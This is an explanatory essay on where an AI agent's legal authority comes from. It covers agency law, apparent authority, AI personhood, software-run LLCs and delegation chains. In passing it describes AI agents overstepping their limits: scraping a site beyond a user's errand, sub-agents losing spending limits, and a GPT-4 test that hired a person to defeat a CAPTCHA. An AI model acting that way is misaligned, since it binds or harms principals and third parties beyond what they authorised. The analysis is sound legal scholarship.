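# Where an AI agent's authority comes from: roles, contracts, statutes and licences

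## Authority, power and access

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for someone rather than only answering questions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It typed and clicked in a web browser, much as a person does, to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. An order makes a contract and a payment discharges a debt, but such acts have their intended legal effect only if a person or body with the power to do them backs them. Authority is the entitlement to exercise such a power, which a person may hold directly or receive from someone who holds it.

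A furniture maker, for example, uses an AI agent to help buy materials. A timber merchant emails the company an offer of oak boards for £14,000, open until Friday, and the agent replies that the company accepts. Whether the company has bought the oak depends on three matters. Settling one does not settle the others, though it is easy to assume that it does.

Access is the technical ability to perform the act. The AI agent had a mailbox and could send from it, so it had access.

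Power is the legal ability to change someone's rights or duties. The company has the power to buy the oak, because the merchant made the offer to the company. But a company can act only through people, and its internal rules may allow only the managing director to commit it to a purchase of this size.

An AI agent's authority to buy depends on whether someone with the power to buy agreed to let the agent use that power. A managing director who sets the system up to accept timber offers of up to £20,000 has agreed to this. If a workshop assistant instead set it up to compare prices, and gave it access to the mailbox so that it could ask merchants for quotations, the system could still send an acceptance from a working account, but nobody with the power to buy would have agreed to let it do so.

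The modern account of legal powers comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor who in 1913 divided the loose term "right" into more exact concepts. For Hohfeld, a person has a legal power when they control whether some legal relation changes, as when an owner gives a thing away. Anyone whose legal position can be changed this way has a matching "liability", which here does not mean that they owe anything. The oak offer gives the company a power to bind both sides by accepting, and the merchant has the matching liability until the offer lapses or the merchant withdraws it.

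Hohfeld also distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to use it and from permission to use it. A landowner who has promised one neighbour never to sell to another still has the power to do so, but breaks the promise by selling. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "authority" both for the facts by which one person authorises another and for the powers that result. It is easy to confuse the two with software as well, where a settings page or a signed form is evidence of a grant but does not by itself establish what the grant allows.

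### Access without authority

Courts dealt with this gap long before software existed. Sir Harold Reckitt, who was going abroad, gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, a power of attorney (a document appointing someone to act for the signer) to manage his affairs. Reckitt confirmed to the bank that the power to sign cheques applied "without restriction". Terrington then drew a cheque on Reckitt's account to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The bank would honour his signature, and the power of attorney, read literally, covered any cheque. In 1929 the House of Lords nevertheless held that Terrington had no authority to draw this one, because nobody could sensibly read the document as allowing him to spend Reckitt's money on himself. The UK Supreme Court reviewed the case in 2023, in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, and confirmed the general rule that authority to act for someone does not cover dishonest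 action against that person's interests. A principal could in theory agree to such action, but the court thought it inconceivable that any sane person would.

Kolt, drawing on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, notes that people can use a delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. With an AI agent this gap can be large, because a mailbox or browser session needed for one task can also be used for many others.

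Engineers have good tools for narrowing access. The best known is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise software to act on their account with another service through a digital token, without sharing the password. The token can be limited to certain operations, and the user can cancel it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting AI agents into online platforms, credits such protocols with making delegation granular and revocable, but adds that they leave open whether software authorised by a user should be protected when the platform objects. A more basic limitation is that a token with permission to make payments shows only that someone approved the connection, not that this person was entitled to spend the company's money.

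An agent can also use the same access for an authorised act and an unauthorised one within a single session. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends an AI agent to a website on an errand, where the agent also scrapes the site for training data for the company that supplies its model. The user's authority covers only the errand. The paper starts from the premise that a delegate exercises the principal's entitlement and needs no new one. It follows that the delegate can do no more with that entitlement than the principal could.

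### Principal, legal agent and third party

The law of agency governs acting through others. In the United States, the standard reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of the case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its definition, agency arises when one person shows assent to another acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. The first person is the principal. The second, who can change the principal's legal position by acting, is the legal agent. A third party is anyone outside the arrangement who deals with the legal agent or is affected by the act. If the furniture maker had sent a human buyer to the timber yard, the company would be the principal, the buyer the legal agent and the merchant the third party.

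Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, notes that the consent between principal and agent may be formal or informal, express or implied. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Ch. 15 Law of Agency*, two people may even create an agency without recognising it, or while saying that they are not creating one, if what they agreed amounts to an agency in law. Under the Restatement, however, an individual can act through an agent only if that individual would have had capacity to act in person, and some acts cannot be delegated at all.

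*An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) divides the consequences of agency into inward-looking ones, which are the duties that principal and agent owe each other, and outward-looking ones, which concern third parties. The chief inward duty is loyalty, which requires the agent to put the principal's interests first. The chief outward consequence is that the agent's acts can bind the principal, which distinguishes a legal agent from someone who merely works for another. Singapore Law Watch contrasts a managing director, who usually has wide powers to make contracts for the company, with a finance manager, whose job may be only to keep the accounts in order. The finance manager may well have more access to the company's money than anyone else there but no authority to bind the company.

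### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority is authority that the principal has really given. It is express when the principal puts it into words, as in "buy oak, up to £5,000 an order". It is implied when the principal has not spelled it out but the task or position reasonably requires it. The Restatement's section on this, reproduced by Open Casebook, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives.

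*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates implied authority with an assistant who is told at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier at $150 over two others at $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of direction, the more expensive service was probably within the assistant's authority. An earlier paper by the same pair, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), adds a $100 limit set by the principal. The $150 courier then exceeds the assistant's authority, and the assistant may have to pay the $50 difference. Stating a limit in an AI agent's instructions can therefore change whether an action is authorized.

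Implied authority can also come with a post. When a board appoints one of its members managing director, it implicitly authorises that person to do what managing directors usually do.

English and American law describe actual authority slightly differently. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, the court treated it as depending solely on what the principal and agent have agreed. The Restatement's test is whether the agent, when acting, reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants the act done. The two tests will usually give the same result when the principal and agent are both people. The American test is harder to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

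Apparent authority arises where the principal has led a third party to believe that someone has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on that belief. Suppose the furniture maker dismisses its buyer and tells nobody. The buyer then orders more oak from a merchant who has dealt with the company for years. The buyer no longer has actual authority, but the merchant can hold the company to the order. In Australian law, the same doctrine is called ostensible authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as resting on a representation made by the principal's own words or conduct.

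An agent cannot create apparent authority by vouching for itself. Otherwise, as Singapore Law Watch observes, anybody with some connection to a company could claim the power to bind it. A job title may not be enough either. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2011 that the title "finance director" carried no specific authority, so banks could not rely on it for loans the director had arranged in the company's name. DeMott and Tan mention an exception. If the principal makes the agent its sole point of contact with the outside world, the agent's own conduct may count. Ordinarily, though, an AI agent's statement in an email that it has authority to buy does not create apparent authority. The merchant has to look for something the company did, such as publishing the agent's email address as the place to send offers.

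The third party's reliance must also be reasonable. Someone who has grounds for suspicion but fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would make loses the protection. Scrutton LJ wrote in the Reckitt litigation that "the apparent authority is the real authority", but *Philipp* rejects this as misleading. Apparent authority protects an outsider who could not see what the principal and agent had agreed, but the act remains unauthorised as between the principal and the agent.

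Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an act done in its name without authority. The American Law Institute's case-law note *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's rule that the act then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". If the buyer had no authority to order the oak, but the managing director hears of the order and tells the merchant to deliver, the company has ratified it. DeMott's *Ratification* stresses that ratification is unilateral, so the merchant need not agree to it. Among other limits, the principal must accept the whole transaction or none of it, and ratifying on the fifteenth day cannot rescue an option that expires after 14 days.

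### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists called software "agents" long before today's products, and they meant something else by the word. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. Desai and Riedl take their computing definition from this textbook. Robot vacuum cleaners and automated share-trading systems are agents in this sense, which requires no one's consent and need not involve a change in anyone's legal position.

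In law, an agent is a person who consents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between "one person" and "another person" and requires both to assent. Riedl and Desai write that a human agent agrees to the principal's control and faces financial or even criminal penalties for misconduct, while software does neither. DeMott and Tan warn that the legal definition may not fit what people outside the law call agents.

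Scholars disagree about how much this matters. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* treats a user's delegation to an AI agent as structurally similar to delegation between people. Kolt finds agency law valuable for identifying the problems but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and penalties, will work on software. Desai and Riedl accept the comparison only as an analogy and call it a mistake to equate the two kinds of agent. The dispute matters most for duties like loyalty, which presuppose someone who can owe them. Where authority starts is much less open to dispute, because each of these views treats the AI agent as acting for someone else. An AI agent is not a person in law, so no one fills the role of legal agent when it accepts the oak, and its reply must still be traced to someone's authority.

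### Where authority can come from

The source of authority is whatever entitles that person or body to do the act. It may be a role or office, such as that of the managing director or a court officer who sells a debtor's goods under a writ. It may be a legal instrument, a document that itself confers powers, such as Reckitt's power of attorney or a trust deed that lets the trustee invest the trust's money. It may be a contract, such as one in which a customer agrees that a broker may trade on the customer's account. Public bodies generally need a statute, because an official who refuses a benefit or grants a visa exercises a power that legislation created. Some work also requires a licence, a permission without which the act would be unlawful no matter who asked for it. These sources often combine. A hospital doctor who prescribes a drug relies on a job for the authority to treat that hospital's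 patients and on a licence for the authority to prescribe at all, which the hospital cannot grant.

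## Why an AI system cannot be the source of its own authority

All of these sources lie outside the AI agent, however capable it is. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A legal power exists only where a legal rule confers it.
2. The rules now in force confer powers on persons, a term that in law includes companies and governments, and on offices.
3. An AI system is neither a person in law nor the holder of an office.
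4. An AI system therefore has no legal power of its own, and its acts have their legal effect only through a power that someone else holds.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a standard account of how legal rules confer powers in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Criminal law forbids things, and a person who ignores it commits an offence. The law of wills instead gives people the power to leave property to others. Someone who signs a will without the necessary witnesses has broken no law, but has not made a will either, because only legal rules enable a signed sheet of paper to pass on a house. Some philosophers hold that certain powers, such as the power to bind oneself by a promise, exist before any law does. That would not help an AI agent much, since granting a visa or buying on a company's account depends on legal rules on any view.

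As for the second step, an office such as a registrar's can outlast everyone who holds it, but nobody can use its powers while it is vacant. The third step depends on how the law classifies software.

### Computer programs in the Restatement

Section 1.04 of the American Restatement defines "person" for agency law. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* lists the four kinds: an individual, an organisation with "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations", a government or government body, and any other entity with the same capacity. Under comment e of the section's official commentary, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are, "at present", "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that its designer or user did not anticipate, the user faces the same legal consequences as with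 any other instrumentality.

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's reporter (its principal drafter), compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer may escape liability for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic", an errand of the employee's own. DeMott therefore denies that a program's malfunction lets its user escape liability in the same way, since the program is only a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" but leaves such programs out of its definition of "person". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has also called an AI assistant a tool and not a person.

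The Restatement dates from 2006, and Powell argues that the words "at present" leave room for change. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an owner has trained a dog to fetch beer from a shop that keeps a running tab. Powell accepts that the dog is only a means for its owner to buy beer, but thinks that software that can handle unforeseen situations should have a different status.

Whether that is right depends on why programs fall outside the definition. An article by Joseph Sommer, which the Restatement cites, gives four reasons: a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot be a party to a lawsuit and has no interests of its own. Better software might weaken the reasons about will and interests. It would not affect the other two, because only a change in the law can give a program duties or let it be a party to a lawsuit. Comment e itself relies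 on the capacity for rights and duties.

### Present law and any future law

No AI system is now a legal person, but a legislature could change that, and the third step would then fail. The Restatement would not need amending, because its last category covers any entity to which other law gives the capacity to hold rights and obligations. Legislatures have already granted legal personhood to things other than people and companies. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two human representatives to act in its name.

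Even if a statute let AI systems own property or make contracts, those powers would come from the statute and not from the systems. The Restatement treats companies the same way, since whether a Delaware corporation can act as a principal or an agent depends on the Delaware law under which it exists. A legislature that grants such a capacity can also attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several American states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Such a business has only the powers that the state's law gives it. Some public-law statutes go less far and treat a program's output as an official's decision.

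The stronger claim applies to human beings too, because their legal powers also come from rules. The difference is that existing law gives nearly every adult a general capacity to contract, to own things and to appoint others to act. The furniture maker's managing director can therefore buy a sofa for the family living room without any further grant of authority, whereas an AI agent would need one to buy the same sofa.

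### Greater competence

Suppose the AI agent judges timber prices better than anyone at the furniture maker. It may seem odd that a less capable human should hold the authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best-known theory on which competence matters. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defended a "service conception" of authority, under which authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Under the usual test, the normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the second would follow those reasons better by obeying the first than by relying on their own judgement. If the company loses money whenever its managers overrule the purchasing software, the software seems to meet this test for authority over the managers.

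But Raz's thesis concerns authority over someone, meaning whose directions a person ought to follow. The oak purchase needs authority to act for someone, which changes the legal position of both the company and the merchant. An accountant next door may understand the furniture maker's finances better than its directors do, but still cannot sign its cheques. Similarly, the software's skill gives the managing director a reason to grant it authority, but the director may decline.

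Stephen Darwall disputes Raz's thesis, arguing that someone can have excellent reason to follow an expert's directions even if the expert has no standing to demand obedience. Raz himself accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. So competence does not settle who has authority, even under Raz's theory, which is the most favourable to basing authority on competence.

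### General acceptance

Hart's own theory suggests that an AI system might also acquire authority if enough people treat its deals as binding. Hart thought that a legal system ultimately rests on a "rule of recognition", the test its officials use to identify valid law. That rule exists because officials accept it and use it as a common standard, and no higher law makes it valid. If acceptance can support a whole legal system, it might seem able to support an AI agent's authority too.

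However, Hart distinguished a social rule from a shared habit. Most people in an office may drink coffee at eleven, but a rule exists only if they regard this as a standard and criticise those who depart from it. Merchants who routinely fill orders from AI agents may have only a habit, and they probably assume that a customer is responsible for each order. The practice could become a commercial custom that courts enforce, but the power would then come from the rule the courts had accepted, which would also determine whom the order binds. Law can change through acceptance, so acceptance bears on the contingent claim, but it does not give an AI system a power that no rule has conferred.

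One merchant's belief that an agent has authority counts for even less. DeMott describes a 2006 case in which CSX Transportation sold old railcars to a man who had emailed from a Recovery Express address. The cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. The company had given the man the address, but he had no formal position there. The court held that an email address showed some association with the company but not authority to buy railcars for it. It reasoned that otherwise even the night watchman could make the same contracts as the president. An AI agent that writes from a company mailbox gives a merchant no more evidence of authority than this man did.

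### Emergencies

Sometimes a person can act for another who has given them no authority. English lawyers call this agency of necessity. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station and nobody was there to collect it. The railway put it in a livery stable and recovered the cost from the owner, who had not asked for this. In *The Winson* (1981), a House of Lords case about a stranded ship, Lord Diplock preferred to keep the name for cases in which the rescuer binds the owner to a third party, and to treat claims for expenses separately.

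The doctrine applies only if the person could not get the owner's instructions in time, the action was reasonably necessary, and the person acted in good faith in the owner's interests. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company failed to meet these conditions because it sold a delayed load of spoiling tomatoes without first contacting the owner, which it could have done.

If a haulage firm's AI agent sells a spoiling load of fruit at three in the morning and the conditions are met, the law gives the power of sale to the firm, because the firm is the person in charge of the goods. The firm uses that power through the software. An emergency replaces the owner's consent with a legal rule, but the rule still gives the power to a person. If nobody at the firm knew of the sale, a court might assess good faith by looking at how the firm had set up the system, but this is uncertain.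 The first condition may also be harder to meet than it was in 1921, since software that can find a buyer overnight can usually also message the owner.

### A company without human members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person whose members can arrange its internal affairs largely as they like, through an operating agreement. Since 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that this freedom allows software to run a company with no human being left inside it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the procedure:

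1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The result, if it works, is a company that can own property, make contracts and sue, and that acts on the software's outputs.

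Most of the debate concerns the founder's withdrawal. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that the uniform act on which many states model their LLC laws dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. New York lets the operating agreement set the period, and Bayern suggests it could be a million years. For states that insist on members, Bayern proposes two LLCs that are each other's only member. Another version has 1,000 scattered members, 20 of whom are paid in advance to vote no, and requires 990 members to agree to any change.

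Matthew Scherer replies to Bayern that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute expressly provides for periods without members. Bayern's reading seems to fit the wording better, though a court might still refuse to read the statute so literally.

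LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that the technique works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki argues that companies with no human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, because nobody can imprison software and American states do not know who controls the companies they charter. Ordinary corporations are less open to the technique because, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, current law requires their managers to be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have any legal person as manager.

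Even if Bayern is right about every statute, the software has not authorised itself. The LLC statute creates the company and gives it its powers, and the founder uses a member's power to adopt the agreement that gives the software's outputs legal effect. Bayern starts from the premise that autonomous systems are not legal persons under current law, and that an LLC lets them "emulate" the rights of one. The system doesn't have to be intelligent, as long as its outputs are verifiable. If a simple escrow program could fill the same place in the agreement as an advanced AI system, the authority cannot come from anything about the system. Bayern's comparison of legal personhood to fire, which LoPucki quotes, also describes derived authority, because any holder of fire can pass it on to others.

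One could therefore still trace the authority, but it might lead to a founder who left years ago and can no longer change anything. Bayern concedes that legislatures could repeal the statutes that allow this. But Bayern (2019) wrote on the University of Oxford's law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent autonomous entities.

### Legal personhood for AI

A legislature could also make AI systems persons directly. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) quotes a proposal from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee that the European Commission consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a specific legal status. The Parliament later moved away from the idea, and its 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

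Legal personhood for AI systems still has academic supporters. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) summarises Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's practical case. An AI system that owned property and made contracts would have something to lose, so fines or limits on its computing resources might give it a reason to obey the law. Corporations respond to penalties without being conscious, although they do so through people who fear lawsuits and prison. Powell argues on moral grounds that a system capable of autonomous judgement deserves recognition as an end in itself. The *AI Frontiers* article also warns that companies could use AI persons to escape liability, that AI systems could accumulate wealth and power, and that a developer could copy one system into many voters. It concludes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but that legislatures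 should leave the question open for more advanced agents. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reaches a similar position through a theory that ties personhood to morally relevant interests and the interests of society.

This debate matters much less to the source of authority than it may appear to. The furniture maker's workshop assistant is a person with full legal capacity and still has no authority to accept the oak. An AI system with legal personhood would also need a grant of authority from the company to buy oak on the company's account, though it might buy oak for itself with its own money. A moral claim to recognition, if an AI system had one, would be a reason to protect that system's interests but would not entitle it to spend someone else's money.

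Personhood would matter for the role of legal agent, which requires someone who can consent and owe duties. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that personhood might not be enough even for that role. A model's trainers, its host, the developer who builds on it and the user all give it instructions, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. On this view, an AI agent could not give a user the undivided loyalty that the law expects. This argument depends on how companies now build these systems, so a different design might weaken it.

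### State laws against AI personhood

Bills against AI personhood have appeared in 12 American states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers, and four had become law by September 2026. Idaho's law came first and listed AI alongside animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Newer bills focus on AI and often declare it incapable of consciousness.

| State | Measure | Position by September 2026 |
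|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House, 94 to 2; not among the enacted laws |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Not among the enacted laws |
| Missouri | HB 1769 | Not among the enacted laws |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not among the enacted laws |

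Sources disagree on whether Tennessee's bill has become law. The legislature passed it in April, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it, and *AI Frontiers* includes it among the four enacted laws. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June.

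The bills that have not passed are more detailed. Missouri's *HB 1769* would exclude every AI system from the definition of "person" and from being a spouse. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood.

The enacted laws change little for anyone setting up an AI agent today, because AI systems already had no legal powers in those states. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI system as a legal person without waiting for the legislature, as judges in a common-law system might otherwise have done. A later legislature could still repeal them. The laws also do not affect Bayern's technique, because, as *AI Frontiers* points out, they do not address whether something that is not a person may run a corporation.

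## Tracing an action back to someone who holds the power

An AI agent has no legal power of its own, so anyone judging whether it had authority for an act has to work back from the act to a person or body that could have done it. The check runs in this order:

1. Describe the act by its legal effect.
2. Name the power that the act uses.
3. Find the rule or document that gives this power to someone.
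4. Check that this person or body holds the power now.
5. Check that the holder may exercise it through others, and through software.
6. Check that the grant to the AI agent covers this act.
7. Check the grant's conditions, and whether it has expired or someone has revoked it.

If the trace breaks at any step, the agent had no actual authority. Apparent authority may still bind the principal, and the principal may still ratify the act.

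### From the act to the holder of the power

Logs tend to record acts in technical terms, such as a click on "Confirm", which can hide their legal effect. Suppose a university's AI agent is chasing a refund and accepts $200 "in full and final settlement". The log shows an incoming payment, but the university has also given up the rest of its claim. Royal Roads University's *Signing Authority* (2023), which sets out who may make commitments on behalf of the Canadian university, allows the vice-president for finance to sub-delegate the purchase of goods and services but not the settlement of legal claims. An agent given only purchasing authority under that policy would therefore have no authority to accept the settlement. A single click can also have several legal effects, each of which needs its own source of authority. For example, renewing a subscription can also mean accepting a new arbitration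 clause.

The same policy shows how to trace a power back to its source. The university's Board of Governors gave the president the authority to make commitments, and the president delegated parts of it to employees according to their posts. A dean may commit up to $100,000 and a programme coordinator up to $10,000. Anyone tracing a dean's purchase has to check that the dean still holds the post. They also have to check who held the authority at the time of the purchase, since a signing officer who goes on holiday can temporarily delegate it in writing.

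For certain contracts, the law also requires a signed record of the agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), such a contract generally does not bind the principal without that record, so a manager's spoken "go ahead" would not be enough.

### What the grant covers and when it ends

The sixth step is still needed when an instruction is broadly worded. Under section 2322 of the California Civil Code, even very general authority does not allow an agent to define the scope of the agency. An AI agent told to "look after our suppliers" has to interpret that instruction, but it cannot expand its authority by deciding that looking after suppliers includes lending them money.

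Conditions are easy to overlook because they are often in a different document from the limit. At Royal Roads, the amounts in the table of limits are subject to approval by a supervisor and the finance department, and apply only if enough uncommitted money remains in the budget. A dean with a $100,000 limit therefore cannot use it once the budget has run out.

The rules on how authority ends fit software badly. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and the death of an individual principal ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of the death. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. These rules depend on someone who can receive news and draw conclusions from it. If a sole trader dies on Monday and an AI agent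 orders stock on Tuesday, it is unclear whose notice would count.

A person setting up an AI agent can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent's authority an expiry date. If they revoke it early, they should also cancel the agent's access, because a letter of revocation does not stop a running program. They should tell the merchants who have dealt with the agent too, since apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends.

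### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

A principal can delegate most powers to an agent but must perform a few acts in person, such as swearing a witness statement. The California Civil Code's article *Authority Of Agents* (2009) excludes from agency any act that requires the principal's "personal attention". Under the Restatement, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's.

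Someone whose authority comes only from another person faces a stricter rule, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). The principal chose this delegate, perhaps for their judgement or honesty, and has not agreed to be represented by a stranger.

Kolt takes two exceptions from the Restatement's commentary. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has conveyed, that the principal consents, or in an emergency, when it must protect the principal's interests and cannot reach the principal. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code allows delegation in four cases and "in no others". Unless the principal has forbidden it, an agent can delegate an act that is "purely mechanical", that the sub-agent can lawfully perform and the agent cannot, that people customarily delegate in that place, or that the principal has specially authorised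 the agent to delegate.

Under the California Civil Code's article *Delegation Of Agency* (2007), an agent who employs a sub-agent without authority becomes that sub-agent's principal, and the original principal has no connection with the sub-agent. But a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the original principal just as the first agent does. Under the Restatement, the first agent remains responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

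It is less clear whether a manager who uses an AI agent has delegated anything. If, as the Restatement's commentary says, a program is only its user's instrument, the manager is exercising their own authority and there is no second delegate. The California section also supports this reading, since it concerns delegation to "another person". The reading is convincing where the manager has chosen the supplier and the software merely sends the order, but less so where the software also picks the supplier and negotiates the price. The company gave the authority to a manager whose judgement it trusted, and in that case the manager has let software replace that judgement.

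An organisation's own rules may be stricter than the general law. Royal Roads' policy allows only an employee with the necessary authority to commit the university. An AI agent cannot be an employee, so the policy permits its use only if its act counts as the employee's own. The vice-president for finance has the final decision on such questions of interpretation. Adding a sentence about software to the policy would be better. Public bodies also have their own doctrines, such as the *Carltona* principle, which allows British officials to act in a minister's name.

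### AI agents that start further agents

An AI agent can also start other AI agents. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early system that created more agents to help with its tasks. An agent that handles supplier contracts might start one agent to compare prices and another to negotiate.

*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that an AI system could not be a legal sub-agent. A sub-agent is personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. In the paper's view, an AI system meets neither condition, because it has no assets to pay damages and cannot give the principal undivided loyalty. If so, however many AI agents take part, none adds a new legal agent to the chain, and the action is traced back to whoever set up the first AI agent.

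But limits are more likely to get lost in a long chain. If the first agent tells the negotiating agent to "get the best terms" and omits the manager's spending limit, the negotiating agent may accept a five-year deal that the manager could not have signed. The act then fails at the sixth step, even though every agent followed the instruction it received.

Kolt raises several questions about sub-agents:

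- When should an AI agent have authority to appoint one?
- May it appoint a human being?
- Should a sub-agent report only to the AI agent that created it, or also to the human principal?
- How should it resolve a conflict between the two, when the human may know much less than the AI agent does?

The tracing procedure partly answers the first two questions. An AI agent may start another if the person behind it has allowed this, expressly or by implication, and had the authority to allow it. But permission to use software tools does not obviously include permission to hire a human, which involves making a contract. Kolt cites a test in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to recruit a crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Kolt thinks conventional agency law can help with reporting and conflicts but is unlikely to resolve them completely. Reports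 to the human principal at least make a trace possible, which matters because the AI agent in the middle may not have passed on the limits correctly.

Engineers try to preserve limits through "attenuation", where each delegate receives only a subset of what the delegator may do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) combines this with conditions, such as permission to act only in the EU. Unlike a written contract, this chain of delegation exists while the software runs, and the system checks it continuously. Attenuation requires a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower, and the paper acknowledges that this depends on the field. A €50,000 limit is clearly narrower than a €100,000 one, but categories may be harder to compare, since neither "office equipment" nor "computing" contains the other.

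Attenuation also cannot fix a defective first grant. Suppose a manager who may commit €100,000 gives an AI agent a limit of €200,000, and that agent gives a second agent a limit of €150,000. The second grant is narrower than the first, but both limits exceed the manager's own authority. Digital credentials can prove that each grant stays within the one before it, but someone still has to check how much authority the manager had.

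*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an AI agent that can do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, give it to another agent with which it has established trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. The paper treats this choice largely as a matter of cost and trust, but the choice can also change the legal position, because using another company's agent brings that company into the transaction. The manager may have to accept the company's terms and show it confidential information, and needs authority for both.

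### A three-year renewal

Suppose a manager may commit a company to at most €100,000 per contract. The manager's AI agent, whose task is to keep supplier contracts from lapsing, renews one for three years at €48,000 a year.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Legal effect | The company must pay €144,000 over three years |
| Power used | Making contracts on the company's account |
| Source | The board's signing policy, which gives the manager's post a limit of €100,000 |
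| Held now | Yes, the manager is still in post |
| Use through software | Yes, the policy allows it for purchasing |
| Covered by the grant | No, the total is €44,000 over the limit |
| Conditions and expiry | Budget approved and grant still in force, but this cannot cure the excess |

The mistake is easy to make because the purchasing system may show only the annual price. A program that compares €48,000 with €100,000 will let the renewal through each time.

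Organisations that have considered this count the whole commitment. The US Postal Service's *2-41.6 Actions Exceeding a Contracting Officer's Delegated Authority* requires officials who sign its contracts to estimate the probable total value, including options and renewals that may extend the contract. Royal Roads University has a similar rule for amendments, which can be stricter because the signing officer must count the total value of the amended contract. If the supplier's original contract was for one year at €48,000 and the renewal amends it, the total becomes €192,000. Even a two-year renewal would bring the total to €144,000, whereas a separate two-year contract would cost €96,000 and fall within the limit.

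If the limit were worded as "€100,000 in each financial year", the manager would probably have authority for the three-year renewal, provided nothing else used up the allowance. If the policy doesn't say whether the limit applies to each year or to the whole contract, the total is the safer measure, because the company owes all of it once the agent accepts. That argument would be weaker if the company could leave after each year without penalty, although the Postal Service's rule would still count the later years that the official expects the contract to run.

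The manager cannot authorise the AI agent to sign the renewal, because the manager's own authority stops at €100,000. Someone with a higher limit has to approve it. At the USPS, an official may exceed the usual limit for a particular action if a colleague who has the necessary authority, and may redelegate it, does so in writing. The document goes into the contract file. The AI agent could instead sign a separate two-year contract, but it would have to check the price clause first, because a 10% increase in the second year would bring the total to €100,800, which is over the limit.

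### Several candidate principals

The renewal had an obvious principal. A principal is harder to identify when a user gives the instruction, another company runs the service and a third developed the model.

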